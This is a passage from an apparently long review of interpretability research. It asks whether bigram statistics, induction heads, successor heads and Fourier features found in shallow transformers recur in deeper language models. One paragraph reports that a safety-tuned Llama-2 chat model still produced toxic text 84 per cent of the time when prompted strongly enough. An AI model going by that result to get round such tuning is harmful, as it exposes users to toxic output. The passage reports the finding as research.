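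The direct path is a poor bigram model in the trained models that Chang and Bergen (2025) tested in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They kept the embedding, unembedding and normalisation parameters, set everything else to zero, and compared the resulting predictions with bigram counts using surprisal, which is −log of the probability assigned to the token that comes next in the text. The correlation with bigram surprisal was 0.31 for Pythia 160M, 0.63 for Pythia 1B and 0.68 for a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. Even these correlations may overstate the match, because rare words have high surprisal under almost any language model, which by itself raises the correlation.

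### A bigram model inside the layers

Chang and Bergen's main experiment searched the rest of the network. They looked for a bigram subnetwork, meaning one that reproduces bigram predictions on its own. Trying every subset is impossible, so they used a method called continuous sparsification:

1. Freeze the trained weights. Give each weight in the layers an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function converts to a mask value between 0 and 1, and multiply the weight by its mask value.
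2. Adjust the mask values, but not the weights, by gradient descent.
3. Make the sigmoid steeper at every step, so that the mask values move towards 0 or 1. At the end, round them to a choice between deleting and keeping each weight.

The search minimises

loss = cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's prediction) + λ × average mask value

The first term rewards a match with the bigram distribution, and λ controls the penalty for keeping parameters. Chang and Bergen tried eight values of λ, from 0 to 1,000. They never masked the embedding, unembedding or normalisation parameters. The table gives the best correlation they found for each model, alongside the intact model's correlation.

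| Model | Layers | Bigram subnetwork | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 0.961 | 0.737 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 0.964 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 0.983 | 0.650 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 0.987 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 12 | 0.987 | 0.680 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.985 | 0.582 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.986 | 0.583 |

The full models' predictions are far from bigram predictions, and the gap is generally wider in the larger models. Yet every model contains a subnetwork whose predictions almost match those of a bigram model. The models differ in width as well as depth, so the table can't isolate the effect of adding layers, but it does show that the search still finds such a subnetwork at 36 layers.

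The subnetworks also stay about the same size regardless of the size of the model. As Chang and Bergen allowed them more parameters, the correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million. Much smaller subnetworks come close to the same correlation. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17 per cent of those outside the embeddings, reaches 0.959, and in GPT-2 large, one with 0.10 per cent reaches 0.946.

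Most of the parameters are in MLP blocks, and the first MLP block holds more of them than any other part of the network. In the final version of Pythia 1B, 82.1 per cent are in MLP blocks and 17.9 per cent are in attention. Within attention, the value and output matrices hold nearly twice as many as the query and key matrices, which makes sense for a prediction that doesn't depend on earlier tokens.

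### What a mask can find in random weights

A search over hundreds of millions of on-off choices might build a bigram model out of almost any large collection of weights, whether or not training had put one there. To test this, Chang and Bergen ran the search on networks with random weights, with λ set to zero.

| Parameters available to the search | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
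|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layers, trained embeddings | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random layers, random embeddings | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| No layers, trained embeddings | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

In a wholly untrained network, the search does worse but still finds a fair imitation of bigram statistics. With trained embeddings (which here include the unembedding), random layers work about as well as trained ones. The high correlations in the first table are therefore mostly evidence about the embeddings and the power of the search, rather than about what the layers learned.

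Without a penalty on parameter count, the search keeps about half of the parameters, so this control does not show whether random layers would also yield a good match from 0.17 per cent of their weights.

The embeddings evidently contain a great deal of information about next tokens, but in a form that the unembedding cannot use directly. Chang and Bergen also replaced all the layers with a single linear map, fitted to turn embeddings into the output of the bigram subnetwork. The correlation rose to 0.94 for Pythia 1B and 0.92 for the retrained GPT-2 small, but only to 0.62 for Pythia 160M. So in the first two models, one linear transformation accounts for most of the difference between the direct path and a bigram model.

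The first layer of a trained model appears to supply something similar. For each layer, Chang and Bergen fitted one linear map from its activations back to the token embeddings and another forward to the final activations, then computed the median angle by which each map rotates its input. Across the first layer of GPT-2 large, the angle between the activations and the embeddings rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees, while the angle to the final activations falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. This turn occurs in the intact model, so the search for subnetworks did not create it. The bigram subnetworks reproduce the turn, although less fully in Pythia 1B. Random subnetworks with the same number of parameters in each block reproduce much less of it.

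Chang and Bergen also tested whether the model depends on the bigram subnetwork's weights. They ran the same kind of search, this time for the small subnetwork that best reproduces the full model's own predictions. As they increased the penalty on parameters, the pruned network became more similar to a bigram model than to the original model. In Pythia 1B, it contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork's weights, 15.3 times as many as expected by chance. This suggests that when a language model can keep only a small fraction of its parameters, bigram prediction is close to the best use of them.

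They also deleted the bigram subnetwork from the full model. This did about as much damage as deleting the optimally pruned subnetwork, and sometimes more. The model began repeating one frequent token. Deleting the same number of random weights from the same blocks had almost no effect.

The ablation shows that the model depends on these weights, but not that it depends on them for bigram prediction. Many of them are in the first MLP block, whose output reaches every later layer, so removing them could disrupt many computations unrelated to word pairs. Chang and Bergen do not claim that trained models make a bigram prediction in an early layer and then refine it. They point out that the usual tools can't settle whether this happens. Applying the unembedding directly to early activations misses many predictions, while fitting a linear map first can produce good bigram predictions from the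 embeddings alone.

### Bigrams during training

A separate line of evidence comes from watching models learn, which requires no mask. An earlier paper by Chang and Bergen, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), followed the distance between models' predictions and those of simple counting models. The models first approached unigram statistics, which give each word's overall frequency and ignore context. They then moved away from these and towards bigram statistics, reached a point of closest approach, and moved away again. Choshen and colleagues reported a similar early resemblance to counting models in 2022. Chang, Tu and Bergen extended the comparison in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). Their models were most similar to a unigram model at around step 1,000, then to models that use two, three, four and five words, in that order. (An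 n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens.)

The sequence does not depend on attention. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 saved versions of models. The models included Pythia models, ranging from 14 million parameters and six layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers, as well as Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that summarise earlier text in a running state instead of attending to it. All the models passed through the same phases. When the three architectures were trained in parallel on the same data, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

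By the end of training, small and large Pythia models are about equally close to five-word statistics, but the small ones stay closer to one- and two-word statistics. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to replace these simple predictions with better ones. Even in the largest models, a weighted combination of word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity in meaning to the context explained at least half of the variation in predictions. The models also still gave frequent words more probability than five-word statistics alone would predict.

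This recurrence in behaviour is temporary, because a deep model behaves much like a zero-layer model for only part of its training. The bigram subnetworks suggest that the model retains the bigram information after it stops behaving this way. Chang and Bergen repeated their search on saved versions of Pythia 1B and found that the subnetworks performed best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had been closest to bigram predictions. The model was apparently still getting better at bigrams after its output had begun to reflect other things.

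After that, the bigram information slowly became harder to extract. Chang and Bergen estimate that a subnetwork of half a million parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end of training, step 143,000. The subnetwork also spread to later layers and further into attention. They tentatively suggest that training gradually adapts some of the same weights to subtler predictions. The first MLP block was the subnetwork's main site throughout, even at step zero, when every weight was random, so that part of the pattern must come from the architecture and the search. They suggest that larger gradients in early layers may be responsible.

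### Why bigrams come first at any depth

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this order by deriving formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. The transformer has attention but no MLP blocks, and its tokens enter as one-hot vectors, so its output matrix W_O corresponds to W_U W_E on the direct path.

Training starts with all weights at or near zero, so at first the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/|V|. Gradient descent then changes each entry of W_O in proportion to the difference between how often a pair occurs and how often this uniform guess would have it occur:

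B(a, b) = P(a) P(b | a) − P(a)/|V|

If token a makes up 1 per cent of the text, token b follows it 30 per cent of the time, and the vocabulary has 3,000 words, the two parts are 0.003 and about 0.000003, so the entry rises. After s steps with learning rate η, W_O is approximately sη times the matrix B, with an error of at most 3s²η².

The other weights take longer to grow. The value matrices, which combine bigram statistics with a record of which tokens occur earlier in the same context, grow with the square of sη, and the attention matrices grow roughly with its fourth power. When sη is 0.02, its square is 0.0004 and its fourth power is 0.00000016, so the model learns word pairs well before it learns where to attend.

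None of these leading formulas depends on the number of layers. Every layer begins with the same approximate weights, and a three-layer network initially moves towards the same word-pair statistics as a one-layer network. However, the guarantee holds only if the number of layers is at most a quarter of the square root of the context length, which allows 11 layers for a context of 2,048 tokens, and the period it covers can shrink with depth. The matrix B contains probabilities weighted by how common the first token is, whereas the zero-layer optimum contains logarithms, so the formula describes only the start of the path to a bigram model.

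In a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the learned weights had a cosine similarity of more than 0.998 with the formulas over 100 passes through the data at a low learning rate. At ten times that rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, and the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

Im and colleagues also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, which does have MLP blocks. They could not read the statistics directly from its weights, so they compared patterns of similarity between tokens. Early in training, the token representations in all layers agreed strongly with the formula for the value matrices. This agreement later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Removing the MLP's contribution made a difference only in the first layer, where the MLP seemed to give tokens this structure. That matches the location of Chang and Bergen's subnetworks, although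 the two studies measured different things.

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) found a similar progression in embeddings in *Context Staircase*. When training starts from very small random weights, a token's embedding first reflects the distribution of the labels that go with it, which in language modelling are next tokens, and only later reflects combinations with other context tokens. They attribute this to the training signal, which is multiplied by another embedding for each additional context token. If embeddings start at a scale of 0.01, each such factor makes the signal about a hundred times weaker until the embeddings have grown. This may partly explain why trained embeddings carry so much bigram information even in models that predict from long contexts.

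### Word pairs in the weights of OLMo-7B

Jet expansion is another way to examine the same information. It can extract a table of word-pair scores ("jet bigrams") from a model's weights. Chen and colleagues applied it to versions of OLMo-7B, an openly released language model, saved over 555,000 training steps, using only paths that skip attention.

At the start of training, the highest-scoring pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling". Sensible pairs such as "at least" replaced them, and the top ten had largely settled by about step 200,000. Chen and colleagues then took the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs at the end of training and counted how many were already at the top at each earlier step. This number kept rising steadily long after step 50,000, when the loss had almost stopped improving. Because the target pairs come from the final model, this shows only that the table was still changing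 in a consistent direction. The 1,000 most common bigrams in real text also gained probability over time, which supports the stronger reading that the table was becoming more accurate.

Individual pairs behaved differently:

- "&amp", a fragment of web-page code with essentially one continuation, rose gradually and then levelled off.
- "make sure", in which both words have many other partners, was still rising at the end.
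- "at least" rose to a very high score early and then fell.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the score for "at least" fell because the model had seen more of the words that can follow "at". The fall would also fit Elhage and colleagues' idea of a residual, because the paths without attention can contribute less to predicting "least" as attention learns to recognise when it is likely. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

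Word-pair statistics can also persist when later training changes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning turned Llama-2-7B into a chat model and cut its score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, from 21.25 to zero. But the probability that its jet bigrams gave to a list of toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. When prompted strongly enough, the chat model produced toxic text 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the original. The statistics that remained in the weights may have contributed to that text.

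### Handing short patterns to a lookup table

If deep models devote early layers to local word statistics, supplying those statistics by other means should free the layers for something else. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did this with a module called Engram, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens and uses each sequence as a key to look up vectors in a very large learned table. It then compares the retrieved vector with the current residual stream to compute a gate between 0 and 1:

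gate = sigmoid(normalised stream · normalised key vector ÷ √d)

Here d is the width of the stream, and the key vector is a learned projection of what the table returned. Engram multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds the result to the stream. The gate lets the model ignore an entry that doesn't suit the context.

Engram's shortest keys are two tokens long, while a zero-layer model predicts from a single token. A table entry for two tokens can help predict the third, so it holds trigram information, and bigram statistics are left to the network. Engram therefore tests the next simplest kind of statistic after bigrams.

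An ordinary model takes several layers to put such short sequences together. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work, which decoded what a model represented at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model represented a country in the first three layers and a title in layers 4 and 5, and it did not represent Diana herself until layer 6.

Cheng and colleagues trained two 30-layer models with 26.7 billion parameters each and equal computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. In one model, an Engram table with 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of these blocks; the other model was the baseline. When the researchers applied the unembedding to intermediate layers, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the baseline. They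 also compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to around layer 12 of the baseline.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table effectively makes the network deeper. The size of the shift may not be typical, though, because they computed CKA at the last tokens of named entities, where a table of short phrases should help most. Results on other tasks suggest a wider benefit. For instance, accuracy on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, rose from 50.9 to 55.9 per cent.

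The table also works best in early layers. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single Engram module at layer 2, after one round of attention, reduced the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Placing the module deeper reduced the benefit. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the large model after training, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. The model evidently relied on the table for much of its factual recall, though part of the drop may have occurred because it had never run without the table in training.

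*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) tested an extra table with single-token keys, as in a zero-layer model. The table brought no benefit and slightly worsened the training loss, though longer keys did help. We would expect this if the embeddings and early layers already handle single-token statistics well. The paper also attached a table trained with a 7-billion-parameter model to a 0.7-billion-parameter model, which was able to use it. Short-phrase statistics can therefore transfer between models of different sizes, at least when they are stored in a separate table that the new model learns to read.

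Developers have since put such tables into models for general use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters of Engram memory, split between an early layer and a middle layer and keyed by sequences of two to four tokens. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among models with a similar design.

But a model does not necessarily use a table it is given. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that had an n-gram memory of this kind but barely used it after training. By then, their gates were open by no more than 1.4 per cent, and the memory changed the residual stream by less than 0.85 per cent of its length. The developers removed the memory with almost no loss of performance, which shrank the larger model from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes. They attribute the lack of use largely to the first two layers, which were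 of a type called Mamba-2. These layers contain convolutions, operations that combine each token with its three predecessors, so the network had already computed the local patterns before it reached the table. The table mostly added noise from unrelated sequences that shared an entry.

In the worked example, the direct path learned less because an MLP path had already supplied most of the log-odds. The same thing happened to the Metis-1.6 memory on a much larger scale. Short-range statistics recur in large language models, but which component holds them depends on what else in the network can supply them. A researcher who looks in a deep model only where the shallow model stored its bigrams will find only some of these statistics, and could wrongly conclude that the rest had disappeared.

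## Do attention circuits found in one- and two-layer transformers reappear in larger ones?

Attention lets a model go beyond bigram statistics by using earlier tokens. One of the simplest ways to use them is to copy them, which helps with prediction because a word that has already appeared in a text is likely to appear again. Copying is a good test of recurrence because researchers worked out how one- and two-layer transformers do it, then searched for the same circuits in models with dozens of layers.

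### Copying with one layer

Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer attention-only model mainly copy tokens. They judged this from each head's OV circuit, which describes how attending to a token changes the logits. In a copying head, attending to a token tends to raise that token's own logit.

Because the table is so large, they summarised it using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted group of tokens that changes its own logits in proportion to those weights, and a positive eigenvalue means the group reinforces itself. Random tables have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while copying heads have mostly positive ones. The test detects copying only on average. For example, the two-token table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the second token lowers its own logit by 1.

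Heads in one-layer transformers copy crudely, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next based on statistics from the training text, regardless of how the current text used them. A few cases come close to taking that use into account. For example, the name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, and some heads respond to "R" by attending to an earlier "Ralph" and predicting "alph". This works only for pairs of tokens that the head has learned individually.

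### Induction with two layers

An induction head can continue a repeated sequence whatever tokens it contains. Suppose the text so far is ABCAB, so that the natural continuation is C. Two heads in different layers cooperate:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back from every position and writes what it finds there into the residual stream. The stream at C now also records that B came before it.
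2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final B. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, which is K-composition. The query matches the key at C, the only position that follows a B.
3. The induction head attends to C. Its OV circuit copies, so the logit of C rises.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as recorded in the stream | Match with the query from the final B |
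|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | No |
| 2 | B | A | No |
| 3 | C | B | Yes |
| 4 | A | C | No |
| 5 | B | A | No |

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues also tested induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places.

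Elhage and colleagues' corrected composition diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which may help them match longer stretches of text. The two-head circuit is therefore a minimal version of induction, even for the model in which the researchers described it.

### Why one layer is not enough

An induction head should predict B after the text ABCA and C after ACBA. In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its location, so it doesn't show which token came before. The model could still get both examples right by attending two positions back, but in real text a token can repeat after any gap.

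Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by giving each head a way to shift its keys without an earlier layer:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. When s is close to 0, the key at C in ABCAB is almost entirely the key of B, which is what an induction head needs. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much in-context learning, meaning improvement at prediction as a model reads more of a text, but one-layer models with the modified keys did. Two-layer models with the modified keys developed it earlier in training than usual. One-layer models therefore lack a specific ability, including information about the previous token in a key, which a second layer usually provides.

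*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) introduces a task that combines stored and copied information. According to *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024), the task's sequences all follow the same bigram statistics, except after certain trigger tokens. The token that follows a trigger stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences. A model can store the shared statistics in its weights and apply them through the direct path, but it needs induction to use the context to predict the token after a trigger.

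### A simple solution can delay a better one

Edelman and colleagues removed the stored part altogether. They generated each training sequence from its own random table of transition probabilities between two or three tokens, so a model could predict well only by counting within the sequence. If there are k possible tokens, a good estimate of the probability that j follows i is

(times j has followed i + 1) ÷ (times any token has followed i + k)

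With three possible tokens, if the current token has had five successors so far and three of them were j, the estimated probability that j comes next is (3 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 0.5. Two-layer transformers learned what Edelman and colleagues call statistical induction heads, which attend to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The heads copy a mixture of those tokens that approximates the right proportions.

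The models learned this in stages. They first gave all tokens equal probability, then predicted from each token's overall frequency in the sequence (unigram statistics), and later switched abruptly to bigram statistics. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that unigram statistics were useless, the models reached the bigram solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of data. The simpler solution seems to have delayed the better one. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that the switch is abrupt because the first layer receives a useful training signal only to the extent that the second layer is already close to its correct weights.

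A similar progression occurs on ordinary text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that two-layer attention-only models behave first like a zero-layer transformer and then like a one-layer transformer during training. They start to differ from a one-layer model at about the time previous-token heads form, and induction heads form later.

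To find out what happens to the one-layer solution, Wang and colleagues used text predictions from a one-layer model as test data and estimated how much information about those predictions each head's weights contained. As the new circuits developed, this information declined in all heads relative to information about ordinary text. At step 8,500, some heads that later became previous-token or induction heads were predicting simple token patterns. Other first-layer heads appear to have shifted from some of their simple patterns to supporting second-layer heads, including one that matches nested brackets. So the one-layer solution recurred in the two-layer model, but training later changed the roles of many of the heads that implemented it.

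### Induction heads in models with up to 40 layers

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not trace the full mechanism through the weights of models with MLP blocks, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the attended token's logit.

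Heads of this kind formed in every model with more than one layer, usually within a narrow window early in training. During the same window, the models suddenly became better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (as a geometric average). The final difference was about the same in two-layer models as in the 13-billion-parameter model.

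In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this benefit. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models. The main evidence there is that the two changes coincide, and they had only about 15 saved versions of each model to time them. They acknowledged that the timing could also be explained another way, since a model may learn to combine heads across layers in many ways at that point, with induction heads as just one result.

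*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared eight finished models and found a rank correlation of 0.57 between a model's highest induction score and its gain from context. With so few models, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.139), so the comparison is inconclusive.

Heads that meet a behavioural definition can also use different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second algorithm in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one to decide where to attend. This produces the same behaviour as the two-layer circuit, but by changing the head's query rather than its keys. The difference probably comes more from architecture than from depth, because the second algorithm needs position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 has this information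 there, but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not. Barez and colleagues conclude that the mechanism generally becomes more complex in larger models but still relies on passing context between layers to find and continue a repeated sequence.

### The same algorithm across Pythia models

Induction heads also serve as parts of larger circuits. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models, from 70 million parameters and six layers to 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, the algorithm has three steps:

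1. Induction heads provide information about the repeated name, John.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use that information to direct later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues checked each step by ablating the heads expected to matter and dividing the effect on the output by the effect of ablating every component that could influence that step. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads in the last step. The results were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and stayed fairly stable in training after the circuit formed.

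The circuits differed in some details. The larger models also used "duplicate-token" heads, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacked. Copy-suppression heads improved performance in Pythia, but had reduced it in the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues caution that they used only tasks that small models can do, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. These results are good evidence that an algorithm can persist in much larger models, although those models were wider as well as deeper.

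### Successor heads

Outputting the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", is closely related to copying. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that do this in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models. They tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens tested, it raised the correct successor above every other member of the same sequence.

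Even in a large model, the path that Gould and colleagues describe is shallow, running from the embedding through the first MLP block and one attention head to the unembedding. The earlier steps are not enough without the head, since decoding the residual stream after the first MLP block gave the right successor less than 1 per cent of the time and tended to produce bigrams such as "first time" and "Sunday morning". In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 had a successor score eight times that of the next best. It also contributed more than any other head to the correct answer in all 64 numbered lists the researchers collected from real text.

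Some of the features this head reads also recur. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the first MLP block found ten "mod-10" features, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "February". Adding and subtracting these features changed the head's predictions in the expected way for many numbers and months, but not for days or letters. Gould and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium.

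However, GPT-2 Large has no head that passes the test for successor heads, although it has far more heads in its 36 layers than the smallest models in the study have. A head type therefore tends to recur across models, but a particular deep model may lack it.

### Which heads do the job, and how many

The heads that perform a role can change during training, even within one model. Tigges and colleagues saw head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M become a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training, then abruptly stop being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head lost that behaviour just as a head six layers later gained more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable, presumably because other heads compensated. There is therefore little reason to expect a head's location to carry over from a shallow model to a deep one.

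Direct copying of layers is an exception. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined a deep model grown from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers and continuing to train. All twelve of the final induction heads it traced descended from four heads in the original model, so the deeper network did not have to learn them again.

Estimates of how many heads a circuit needs vary with the method. Tigges and colleagues defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that preserved 80 per cent of the model's performance. The number of heads and MLP blocks in these circuits increased with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. For induction alone, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports much smaller circuits, which do not grow in proportion to the total number of heads: 3 of 128 heads in Pythia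 1B, 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B and 11 of 384 in Pythia 410M. Pythia 410M might have a larger circuit than Pythia 1B because it has more layers (24 against 16), or because the heads were selected differently.

Architecture or training also seems to matter. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) scored every head in six models on repeated random tokens. In Pythia, the number of high-scoring heads grew with model size, and these heads were scattered across the layers. Qwen2.5 models had fewer, concentrated in the middle and later layers. The paper links this difference to Qwen2.5's use of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, though the two families differ in other ways too. A high score on this test doesn't mean the model needs the head, which may be why the count grows faster than the size of the circuits in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*.

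Larger models may have more ways to compensate for a weakened head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that promote them, compared how induction scores changed in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, most heads changed in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some induction heads strengthened as others weakened.

### Induction heads lose importance for few-shot learning

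An attention head can recur in a larger model but matter less there. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In few-shot learning, the model must infer from several examples in the prompt how to handle a new input. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate.

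To identify function-vector heads, researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted each head's recorded average. A head scores highly if this raises the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers. In each model, they compared the 2 per cent of heads that scored highest for induction with the 2 per cent that scored highest as function-vector heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads therefore tends to remove some function-vector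 heads too, which could make induction look more important than it is.

In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally. Anyone who had studied only that model would have overestimated the role of induction heads in few-shot learning in larger models.

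The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is partly about what to measure. They used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads evidently still help large models predict ordinary text. Ablation may also understate their contribution to few-shot learning if other heads can take over their role.

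Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. If so, this differs from the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, where a simpler solution seems to have hindered learning of a more complex one.

### Do large models' induction heads do other things?

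The usual test for induction heads uses random tokens, which are unlike normal text. Critics object that passing the test shows only what a head does in an artificial setting. In a large model, the same head may often do something else, and calling it an induction head would then exaggerate its similarity to those in two-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues found heads that do more than repeat text. One in layer 7 of their 40-layer model helps with translation. As the model processes a German sentence, the head attends to the word in the English or French version whose meaning should come next. Another helps sort short phrases into categories. Given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", it directs about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines in the correct category. Both heads also pass the test on random tokens.

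They reply that literal copying may be a special case of a more general rule, which is to find an earlier place where something similar occurred and predict something similar to what followed. On this view, heads in large models run the two-layer algorithm on more abstract features computed by earlier layers. A word could match its translation the way two copies of a token match each other. Describing the head as a literal copier would then be too narrow, but it would still have one function.

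This is plausible, but Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer these heads to confirm it. The attention half of the algorithm also recurs more clearly than the copying half. The translation head scores 0.85 for attending to the right token but only 0.20 for copying it, while a head that copies literally scores 0.75 and 0.89. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further.

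Some other heads are harder to describe with a single general rule. Gould and colleagues attribute 38 per cent of the loss reduction from Pythia-1.4B's successor head to succession. The same head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager", copies earlier tokens, and favours larger numbers over smaller ones. Defenders of the single-function view think that most induction heads mainly perform induction on ordinary text, but they base this on informal inspection of many examples. Heads can specialise in small models too. Wang and colleagues found two induction heads in their two-layer model, and one was more involved in repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters, which are common in computer code.

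## Do shallow and deep networks solve small algorithmic tasks with the same features?

Nobody can yet fully explain what even a two-layer transformer does with ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a deeper model does the same things in the same way. The comparison is easier on small algorithmic tasks, because researchers can list every possible input, train hundreds of networks of different depths on the same data, and sometimes explain nearly everything a network computes.

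The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12, and three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Trained networks often arrange the numbers around a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The embedding of a number a then contains the coordinates

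(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

The frequency k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle as a goes from 0 to p. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, and a network usually has several sets of them, each with its own frequency.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that start from such a circle. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. For 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, it works as follows:

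1. Each hour is worth 30 degrees. The number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 sits at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. The network multiplies coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles. The new coordinates are 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the point at 390 degrees, or one full turn plus 30.
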